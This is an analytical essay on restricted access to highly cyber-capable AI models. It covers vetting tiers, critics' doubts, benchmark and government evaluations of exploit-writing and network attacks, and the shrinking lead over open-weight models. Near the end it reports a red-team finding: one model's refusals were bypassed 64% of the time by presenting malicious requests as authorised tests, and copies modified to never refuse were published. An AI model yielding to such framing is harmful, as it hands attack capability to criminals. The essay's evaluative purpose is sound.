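The Shrinkpic volunteers could now apply for Defense Access with a paid subscription, a passport and perhaps a live selfie. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work.

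Anthropic's broadest tier, Defense Access, withholds most of the offensive capability, as Daybreak Blue does. Help Net Security reports a test in which Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges and five attempts at each. Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. OpenAI used different tasks, so its figures aren't comparable with these, but both companies put the big jump in capability between the broadest tier and the next one.

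OpenAI and Anthropic still differ in some ways. OpenAI said in August that approved individuals could get Red, whereas Anthropic admits individuals only to its broadest tier. But that tier loosens the safeguards on Mythos, while OpenAI's Blue does not loosen those on Astra, so Anthropic is now more open in this respect.

The dispute in April therefore arose partly because the companies had different models. OpenAI was offering a more permissive version of a model the public could already use, so wide access added fairly little risk. When OpenAI had a model it considered Critical, it began with a handful of partners, as Anthropic had done. Anthropic may still have been wrong to admit only fifty organisations in April, because it might have been able to run something like Defense Access from the start, and six months is a long time for a small testing firm to wait.

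### Doubt about the danger

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He complained that news outlets had repeated Anthropic's claims until everyone believed Mythos was better than other models at finding software flaws, which he said "is just not true." He accepted that the project was finding many flaws, some of them dangerous. But partners had patched almost none of them, something about the data looked wrong to him, and Anthropic would not release the details.

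This doubt reflects a serious problem with any restricted release: most people who want to check the claim that a model is too dangerous to sell can't get the model. They have to rely on the developer's tests and on partners it selected, even though the developer gains a reputation for having the strongest model in the industry. On this view, Anthropic has to prove its claim, and asking for trust isn't enough.

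Other sceptics, security experts whom Axios did not name, argued in April that many of the vulnerabilities AI tools identify are neither new nor easy to exploit. Clive Robinson, commenting under Schneier's post, claimed without giving figures that developers already knew about nearly everything Mythos had found and had decided it wasn't worth fixing.

Robinson's claim looks too strong. Automated tests kept missing the FFmpeg flaw, so it seems unlikely that developers had noticed it and dismissed it. A later model from another company offers further evidence against the claim. International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, though the outlet warns that independent verification is limited.

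Schneier's own claim is harder to assess because he offered no comparison between models. One of his readers, Chris Drake, rightly pointed out that if Anthropic has withheld the data, Schneier can't know that Mythos is no better. The secrecy supports the complaint that Anthropic hasn't proved its claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

Schneier wrote about *finding* flaws, while Anthropic's case for the restriction depends more on Mythos Preview's skill at *exploiting* them. The case would therefore survive even if Schneier is right about finding. To refute it, a sceptic would have to show through tests that models already available to attackers could write comparable exploits.

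Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, but a count from one model doesn't show how many another would have found with the same money and staff. CNA adds that Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, because its data come from a survey of a limited number of partners, but outsiders have no way to check that estimate.

OpenAI's later caution about Astra is better evidence that such models are dangerous, because OpenAI delayed its own product after spending the spring arguing for wide access. It isn't independent evidence, though, because a frightening model may attract customers for defensive cybersecurity, and Fortune reports that OpenAI regards those sales as a critical source of revenue.

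Even if Schneier is right about Mythos, the danger may not be small. If several public models can do what Mythos does, attackers have them too. Restricting Mythos would be pointless, but a hospital would have more reason to worry about its unpatched servers.

### Public control of the choice

On the public-control view, a choice that distributes protection and risk across the public should belong to someone who answers to the public. Even if Anthropic was right about the danger, the head start and the quality of its partners, it decided that JPMorganChase would have the model in April and that many water companies would wait until June or later. The people who drink those companies' water were not Anthropic's customers and had no vote. If Anthropic was wrong about the danger, it had no good reason to give some very large companies a better tool than their smaller competitors had, and the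 competitors had nobody to appeal to.

Some people who support restricted access accept much of the case for public control. Shevlane, Ee and Kraprayoon all see a role for public bodies in setting the rules or the priorities. But none of them thinks a developer must offer a dangerous model to everyone until a public body has acted, so they don't go as far as the view that a company should never make the choice.

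OpenAI would reply that objective criteria remove most of the need for an official or executive to choose who gets access, because anyone who proves a legitimate purpose can get in. This works reasonably well for the broad tiers, but someone still has to write the criteria, and the companies use their judgement for the highest level of access. OpenAI decides whether an organisation is suitable for Red. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" when it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it rejects can reapply to Anthropic after seven days. A supporter of public control would want published reasons and an appeal to somebody outside the company.

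A developer still has to decide what to do until public controls exist. Before the June expansion, President Trump was expected to sign an order creating a process for the government to warn critical institutions about AI-discovered vulnerabilities before the models became public. The signing was postponed after objections from Trump and the technology industry, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic already had the model, and releasing it to everyone or locking it away would also have been a private decision with public consequences. The argument for public control therefore can't show that Anthropic was wrong to choose partners in April. It is stronger against a company that keeps choosing them for years under rules it can change at will.

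Government involvement so far has depended heavily on companies choosing to cooperate, and they could decide not to. When OpenAI delayed Astra, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, in the words of Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

It also matters which country's government has control. Anthropic works with the US government to review applicants for Specialized Access, but Glasswing has partners in more than 15 countries. The defences of a power company outside the US may therefore depend partly on officials who are not accountable to voters in that company's country. Governments also have a conflict of interest, because their intelligence services use unpatched flaws to spy on other countries. An independent body might avoid both problems, but someone would have to create it and give it enough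 technical staff to judge the developers' claims.

### Where the four views disagree

The table compares these views with the case for a head start. Some entries are inferred from a view's reasoning because its supporters have focused on other questions.

| Question | Head start for chosen defenders | Wide verified access | Doubt about the danger | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the danger? | Large, mainly because the model can write working exploits | Serious, but it depends on the user as well as the model, and weaker models already help attackers | Unproven; Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws | Someone other than the developer should assess it |
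| How long is the head start? | Anthropic estimated six to twelve months in June | Short, so defenders should get tools quickly | Perhaps none, if other models are as good | A public body should decide when the restriction ends |
| What should happen in that time? | Partners repair the software on which most people depend | As many legitimate defenders as possible find and fix their own flaws | Anthropic should show how many flaws partners have patched | Governments should direct help to the defenders who most need it |
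| Can vetting work? | Yes, for a limited group under strict terms | Yes, for thousands of users, with stricter checks for stronger tools | It matters little if attackers can use other models | Only with published rules and an outside appeal |
| Who gains commercially? | Partners may gain, but the public gets safer software | A short list picks winners and losers | The developer gains publicity from a claim few people can check | The developer has a conflict of interest even if it acts honestly |
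| Who should decide? | The developer, in consultation with government | The developer, by objective criteria that it automates where possible | Nobody should accept the developer's word without evidence | A government or an independent body |

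## How a claim of dangerous capability is tested

An attacker has to find a flaw, exploit it and usually complete several other tasks, so a model's high score on one task is weak evidence that it can do the others.

A thief who wants the customer records of a website that runs Shrinkpic first has to find the missing check among thousands of lines of code. Then he has to build a picture that makes the server run his commands, despite several protections against this in modern operating systems. If he succeeds, he controls only the web server. The records are on another machine, which he has to reach through the company's network before anyone responds to the alerts he sets off. If all this takes three specialists a month, few thieves will bother with a small website. A model adds most to the danger when it does the whole job cheaply for somebody who couldn't have done it alone.

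Most tests cover only part of a claimed capability. CyberGym, for example, gives a model descriptions of 1,507 old vulnerabilities and checks whether it can write code that makes each vulnerable program crash. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the best models probably now score about as high on it as any model can. But making a program crash is much easier than writing a working exploit.

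### Marginal risk

Attackers also have other tools already. *Marginal risk* is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the idea to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and it works equally well for restricted ones. They proposed six steps for assessing a claim that a model is dangerous:

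1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what the model adds to the risk, allowing for those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

People arguing about AI danger often skip the comparison with existing tools. Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws in Firefox proves little by itself, because Opus 4.6 had that ability too. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. In April, attackers could already use Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several capable open-weight models, so Anthropic had to show what Mythos Preview would add.

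### Turning known flaws into exploits

Anthropic's best-known comparison tested how often two models could turn the same browser flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla fixed them all in Firefox 148. Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the flaws, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. They repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times. In 29 more cases, it gained control of a register, one of the processor's small internal stores, which is a step towards a working exploit.

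The comparison between the two models is fair because both worked on the same flaws. But Mythos Preview's 181 successes aren't necessarily 181 different ways to break into Firefox, since Carlini and colleagues don't report how many different flaws were behind them or exactly how many attempts were made. The target was also a test program that imitated part of Firefox without its process sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. To take over a real user's machine, an attacker would also need a way through that barrier.

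Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview could get through such barriers, and in one case combined four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. They withheld the details because nobody had yet fixed the flaws. Withholding them was responsible, but it meant that in April outsiders could inspect the easier result much better than the harder one.

Two new benchmarks soon filled some of the gap. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the Chrome component described earlier. The model receives the patch and a vulnerable copy of V8 with its own sandbox on, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. A program then checks for 16 capabilities, from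 reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the V8 process.

Mythos Preview took full control on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so under the same conditions, although one took full control on two flaws when run with its own proprietary software. The 21 combines results from two versions of the test with three trials each, so Mythos Preview had several attempts at every flaw. In a browser, full control of V8 gives control of one tab, not the whole computer. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them.

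ExploitGym is broader, but easier in that its main test turns off the usual defences. Researchers from Berkeley and three other institutions, with contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, collected 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source software. The model gets two hours for each flaw. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%), against 15 for Opus 4.6, but the researchers told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the flaws allow this kind of exploit at all. Cheng and colleagues also counted break-ins through some other flaw in the same program, which raised the figures to 226 and 36. Like Mythos Preview, one other model could frequently write kernel exploits.

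Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the public confusion about Mythos Preview arose because testers had used two versions. An early version performed about as well as GPT-5.5, while the version that Glasswing partners received was much stronger. Some people who saw no difference between the two models were probably right about the version they had read about.

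Anthropic's work on Linux shows how much defences matter. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known kernel flaws. It picked 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Recalling published exploits may have helped a little, since the model referred to them in a few cases. It also found many new flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit, because the kernel has several layers of protection. The successful exploits needed an account on the machine, which most people on the internet don't have.

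### Searching code that nobody has marked

In the Firefox test and both benchmarks, the model knew which flaw to attack. Anthropic's open-source test is closer to an attacker's starting point. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once at roughly 7,000 entry points, places where a tester can feed data into the code, across about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. They graded the worst crash at each entry point from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next.

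| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | About 250–275 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful across tiers 3 and 4 | (see tier 3) | 10 |

The ten complete takeovers were on separate, fully patched programs, so the model must have used flaws that had not yet been fixed. Ten successes in 7,000 runs is about one in 700, but an attacker who scans automatically can tolerate many failures. Each model was run once at every entry point, which makes it hard for testers to select flattering cases afterwards. The test left out the defenses that may surround a program in real use, though. A stranger on the internet can't always reach the entry points that a tester can, and no one was watching for an attack.

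Anthropic also hired professional security contractors to check how serious the flaws were. In 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, their severity rating matched the model's exactly, and in 98% it was within one level. But the model had already filtered out reports it rated as minor, and Carlini and colleagues don't say whether the contractors saw its rating before choosing theirs. If they did, they may have leaned towards it.

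Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, which now provides a much larger sample. By 2 November, outside firms had rated the severity of 1,868 of these flaws, and their ratings exactly matched Claude's in 88.0% of cases. This is almost the same as the April figure, but most of the agreement comes from flaws rated "high". Of the 302 flaws that Claude had rated critical, the firms rated only 170 (56%) critical and most of the others high. Anthropic had used the 198 reports to estimate that there were more than a thousand further critical flaws. At the newer rate, outside firms would call about 560 of a thousand such flaws critical.

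The firms were more positive about whether the flaws existed, confirming 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. The confirmed findings include duplicates, as well as real flaws that a maintainer may never fix because an attacker could hardly reach them.

### Attacking a whole network

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* begins with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could do before April 2025. On the easier apprentice-level challenges it scored over 85%, which UC Today describes as broadly comparable to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

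The institute also built a simulated corporate network named The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

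With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is therefore better evidence of the gap between the two models than the three completed attacks. It suggests that Opus 4.6 could already do half the attack by itself.

The network was also an easy target because it had no active defenders, it had less defensive software than many real companies, and setting off alerts carried no penalty for the model. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. On a second simulated network, modelled on industrial equipment, it got stuck in the office systems before it reached the machinery.

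Some of these limits make the result understate the model's ability. The model was still making progress when its tokens ran out, and the AI Security Institute expected it to do better with more. The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial network in 3. The April test therefore probably used the weaker early version that Epoch AI describes.

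### Cost and expertise

Anthropic's cost figures are useful if they include failed runs. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $50. But Anthropic couldn't know in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. A criminal group expecting a large ransom could easily afford these sums, but a bored teenager probably wouldn't spend that much.

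There is less evidence about how much expertise a user needs. Anthropic's main example is that engineers without security training got an exploit from the model overnight. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many engineers tried this or how often it failed. Engineers at an AI company also know much more about software than most people, even if they have never studied security.

A better test would measure marginal risk directly by giving half of a group of novices Mythos Preview and the other half the best public model, then comparing how many in each half could break into the same machines in a week. The anecdote does at least suggest that the model needs little guidance. The FreeBSD case supports this, because Mythos Preview found and exploited a seventeen-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, after little more than an instruction to look for one.

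### Whether small models can find the same flaws

That FreeBSD flaw became the subject of a dispute. In April, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of Anthropic's analysis. Fort has a commercial interest in this finding, as the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a startup with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. He gave eight models the part of FreeBSD that contained the flaw, and all eight spotted it. The smallest cost $0.11 per million tokens, less than a two-hundredth of the price Anthropic charged partners for input to Mythos Preview.

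The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on two mistakes that are harmless separately. One open-weight model identified the whole problem, another identified part of it, and a third, which had done very well on FreeBSD, classified the code as robust.

Fort had shown the models the relevant code. For FreeBSD he also told them that the data came from the network, and he often added hints, such as suggesting they consider what happens when a number grows too large and wraps round. Mythos Preview had to search whole projects without such help. A commenter under *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to the difference between finding a needle in a haystack and telling a needle from a single straw. Fort says his results are an upper limit on what the small models would achieve in a fully automatic search.

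After publication, a reader gave one of the small models the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then repeated the test with six models and published the results. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but they also wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the corrected code. Only one model was right in every run.

That error rate would severely hamper a real search. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, the small units that make up a program, and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A model that flags all ten and two-thirds of the sound ones would produce 6,670 reports, of which 6,660 are false. The rate may well be lower on ordinary code, since a function that has just been repaired looks a lot like a vulnerable one. But even if the model flagged only one sound function in twenty, the maintainers would face about 500 false reports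 for ten real flaws.

Fort answers that a good system can do the narrowing and checking, so the model needn't be brilliant. Anthropic's setup works this way. The model ranks files by how likely they are to contain flaws, the search starts with the highest-ranked files, and another copy of the model checks each report. But the model in that setup is Mythos Preview, and a weaker one might rank and check badly. Fort didn't test small models inside such a system or with any tools.

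AISLE's record is better evidence for his case than the small-model test. Its system has found more than 180 flaws that outsiders have validated, including all twelve in one security release of OpenSSL, the encryption library that many websites use. AISLE used models from several companies, and Anthropic's were not consistently the best. So a skilled team could find serious flaws in heavily tested software without Mythos Preview, though this doesn't show that someone without AISLE's engineers could do the same.

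Fort is more cautious in his claims about exploitation. When he described to the small models the technical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome in the FreeBSD exploit, they suggested other ways around it, but he didn't test them. The Decoder notes that his report and another replication report both left open the possibility that Mythos Preview has an advantage in building exploits.

An older Claude model also exploited the FreeBSD flaw. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how Claude wrote a working exploit on 29 March in about four hours of work. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* places this three days after FreeBSD published the flaw and the fix. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an outside company had exploited the flaw with Opus 4.6, but say that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance and Mythos Preview did not. This supports the critics, since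 a skilled attacker with a public model could already exploit at least one of the flaws Anthropic showcased within days of the flaw's publication. But the flaw was fairly straightforward, and the benchmarks suggest that Opus 4.6 would have failed on most others.

### What maintainers reported

Maintainers can judge better than most people whether a reported flaw in their code is real and new. Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Fortune (2026). Epoch AI reports that Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Mozilla's account supports Anthropic's description of a model that does expert work very quickly.

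The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, were less impressed. Mythos Preview found one real flaw of low severity and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer wrote that he saw "no evidence" that it found more or deeper problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos Preview would have found. This is plausible, since the maintainers had reportedly used several of them on curl. But the result could also mean that curl had few flaws left, and we can't tell which explanation is right from one program with so few findings.

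The evidence from the Linux kernel is limited but easy to check. Anthropic's dashboard lists two published kernel flaws that let an ordinary user take control of the machine. Both have CVE numbers, which the kernel's own developers assign, and this is good evidence that the flaws are real. It doesn't establish that only Mythos Preview could have found them, since the dashboard also covers other Claude models.

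Epoch AI also found that published flaws of high or critical severity across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise must come from extra spending, because Anthropic was giving its partners credits for this kind of search. Measuring the model's own contribution would require spending the same amount on Opus 4.6 and counting the flaws it found.

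### The marginal risk of Mythos Preview

The added risk from finding flaws looks modest in April. Expert teams were already finding flaws well with public models, and the clearest gains Epoch AI identifies are fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. These gains would still help an attacker waste less time on dead ends.

The added risk was large for writing exploits. Both benchmarks, which outsiders designed, and the Firefox test support this. ExploitBench gives the model a patch and a vulnerable program, and an attacker has both as soon as a fix comes out, so the most obvious threat is to people who are slow to install updates. If Shrinkpic's volunteers release a patch on 22 March, most careful website owners will have installed it within two weeks, but many won't have by the next day. A thief who can write an exploit in one night could therefore attack more of them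 than one who needs two weeks.

The evidence on whole networks supports the conclusion that risk increases moderately for weakly defended companies, but it supports no firm conclusion about the others. It is plausible that Mythos Preview would turn novices into capable attackers, but this is largely untested. Defenders could respond by installing patches faster, though many are bad at this.

So Anthropic had good grounds for caution in April if it based its case on the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities. Any estimate of marginal risk goes out of date as other models improve. GPT-5.5, which was available to the public with safeguards, later matched the April result by completing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

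### What a hash proves

Anthropic couldn't show most of its evidence in April, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. It published hashes instead. Suppose the researcher who found Shrinkpic's flaw posts a hash of her report on 1 March, and the report itself after the patch comes out on 22 March. Anyone can then compute the report's hash and compare it with the one she posted. If they match, she had exactly this report on 1 March, since changing even a comma would have produced a different hash.

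The match doesn't show whether the report is correct, whether the flaw is serious, or whether she or a model found it. Before she posts the report, the hash proves even less and is useful mainly because it makes a later lie harder. Carlini and colleagues admit that readers can't tell whether the documents behind their hashes are empty. A dishonest developer could also publish hashes of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the correct ones.

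The April post lists fifteen hashes of documents covering browser exploits, a way past a phone's lock screen and flaws in encryption software, among other things. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. That period ended by 20 August for any flaw it had reported by 7 April, but the post still lists all fifteen hashes.

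However, Anthropic has published the details of many other findings. In the spring, outsiders had little to check. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the 244-page system card contained no count of zero-days, no list of flaws and no false-positive rate. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck could tie only one public CVE record directly to Glasswing, according to daily.dev. By November, the dashboard listed about 95 public CVE records and hashes for 7,349 findings.

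Some of the published flaws may be the ones behind the April hashes. One hash was for a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps different customers' systems apart on a shared computer. The flaw let one customer's system write to memory outside its limits. The dashboard now describes a similar flaw in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor that Amazon developed. But the dashboard doesn't connect its entries to the April hashes, and it uses a longer type of hash, so a reader can't confirm a match without the original document.

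The dashboard's system is better than April's in other ways. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company never deletes a hash, even when it withdraws a finding, which makes it harder to hide mistakes. Once the disclosure period ends, a reader can download the document behind the hash and check it. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders never learn what the finding was. The commitment dates also come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so the hash alone doesn't prove the earlier date.

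### How far outsiders can check the evidence

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from easiest to hardest for an outsider to check, not by how much they matter. Public patches are the easiest to check, but they mostly show that Claude models find real flaws, which few critics deny. Claims about novices and about exploits that get through every defence would best justify a restriction, but they are among the hardest to check.

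| Kind of evidence | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| A published flaw with its patch | The FreeBSD flaw | Almost everything about the flaw, by reading or running the code, but not how much of the work the model did |
| A public benchmark with automatic scoring | ExploitBench | The tasks and the scoring, and other models' full runs, but Mythos Preview's runs are missing from the public files |
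| A test by an independent body | The AI Security Institute's network | The general method and results, but only the institute can repeat the test on its own network |
| A maintainer's report | Mozilla's 271 flaws and curl's single one | The resulting fixes, but usually not what another model would have found |
| A developer's own experiment | The 181 Firefox exploits | Whether the method makes sense, but nobody can repeat it without access to the model |
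| An anecdote or an unlisted total | The engineers' overnight exploit | Almost nothing |
| An unopened hash | The April browser exploits | Only that the developer has committed itself to some document |

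## How long the head start lasts

In April, Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in writing exploits. The head start lasts until attackers can get a model that writes them about as well. That could happen if a rival company sells such a model, somebody publishes the weights of one, or somebody steals Mythos or trains a copy on its answers.

### Rival developers

OpenAI was close behind Anthropic. On the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and would also limit it to a few companies. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. It became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the simulated multistage attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses in its tests. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited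 to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

By then Anthropic had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed AISI's simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 runs and outperformed GPT-5.5, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Its lead on the corporate network didn't last long either. By August, four publicly released closed models had completed the network, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 runs, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which AISI produced with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

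GPT-5.5 was further behind Mythos Preview on exploits. On ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's V8, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2 and GPT-5.5 at 40.7, according to a social-media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

None of this helped attackers much by itself. The public could buy GPT-5.5, but its safeguards stopped ordinary users from getting exploits, and OpenAI reserved the more permissive version for vetted defenders. The Glasswing partners therefore kept most of their lead over attackers, even though Anthropic lost much of its own lead over OpenAI in network attacks within weeks.

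The case for restricted release depends on defenders' lead over attackers. A second company's powerful model doesn't help a thief break into Shrinkpic's websites if he can't use it. Even if Anthropic were years ahead of OpenAI, the head start would end on the day another laboratory published the weights of an equally capable model. A rival that sells access to such a model ends the head start only if attackers can get round its safeguards.

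### Open-weight models

Published weights end the head start more completely, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can withdraw the model. Researchers usually measure how far open models lag by finding when the best closed models first matched an open model's score.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July) applied this method to two Chinese models. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the best even when new. AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and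 September 2025. It gave less weight to the network results because it had few networks to test on. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skill comparable to that of Opus 4.6.

These comparisons all involved models older than Mythos Preview. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from them whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. A laboratory that takes four months to match steady progress might need much longer to match a sudden jump.

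Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, made that look likely. It completed the corporate network in one of ten attempts, but it didn't take full control on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The most capable models took full control on an average of 20.

GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap a month later. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, using security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company first gave the model to selected security partners, then published the weights about two weeks later, at the end of August. In a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen, Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons.

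A month after that, Anthropic's researchers announced that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, gives the figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate trial, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. GLM-5.3 worked for about a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an exploit in eight hours for $20.40.

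GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. The model refused a plainly malicious request, but it complied 64% of the time when Anthropic's researchers presented the request as an authorised test. A copy they had altered to stop refusing always complied, and other developers published altered copies within days of the launch.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the danger of models it doesn't control. But this finding also implies a shorter head start than Anthropic claimed for its own project, and CAISI's assessment is broadly consistent with the finding.

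Estimates of the gap still differ:

| Source of the estimate | Date | Open models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | 2025 | Models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| Andrew Strait of AISI, in Figueiredo (2026), *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* | 4 June 2026 | Open models in general | 5–7 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
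| CAISI, reported by Kumari | 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, in Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Undated | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The last two rows differ on whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview by the time it was released. A lag of four months would put it level with the best closed model in April, when Mythos Preview appeared. On Epoch AI's broad index, the lag was six or seven months, so GLM-5.3 had only caught up with the best closed model of January or February, which was much worse at exploits. GLM-5.3 may still have matched Mythos Preview in exploit-writing, which was Anthropic's main reason for the restriction.

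Later tests also suggest that the gap depends on the task. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In November the testing company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with a version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to approved users. Mediafax reports that the OpenAI model met about 81% of the goals and DeepSeek 73%. The gap was wider when the models had to go through one company's network to reach another's. There the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek met 21. An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2–3, compared with $17–46 for the OpenAI model.

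The gap may have disappeared on simpler work. In a November test described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding and exploiting flaws planted in web applications. The test included no Claude models, so it doesn't show how the two compare with Mythos.

For most criminals, a weaker model they control may be more useful than a stronger one that somebody else monitors. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects attackers to run such models privately, without guardrails, and to manage teams of hacking agents that break into networks and spread through them. On this view, attackers gained a serious capability in June, before any open model could match Mythos Preview.

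### Theft and copying

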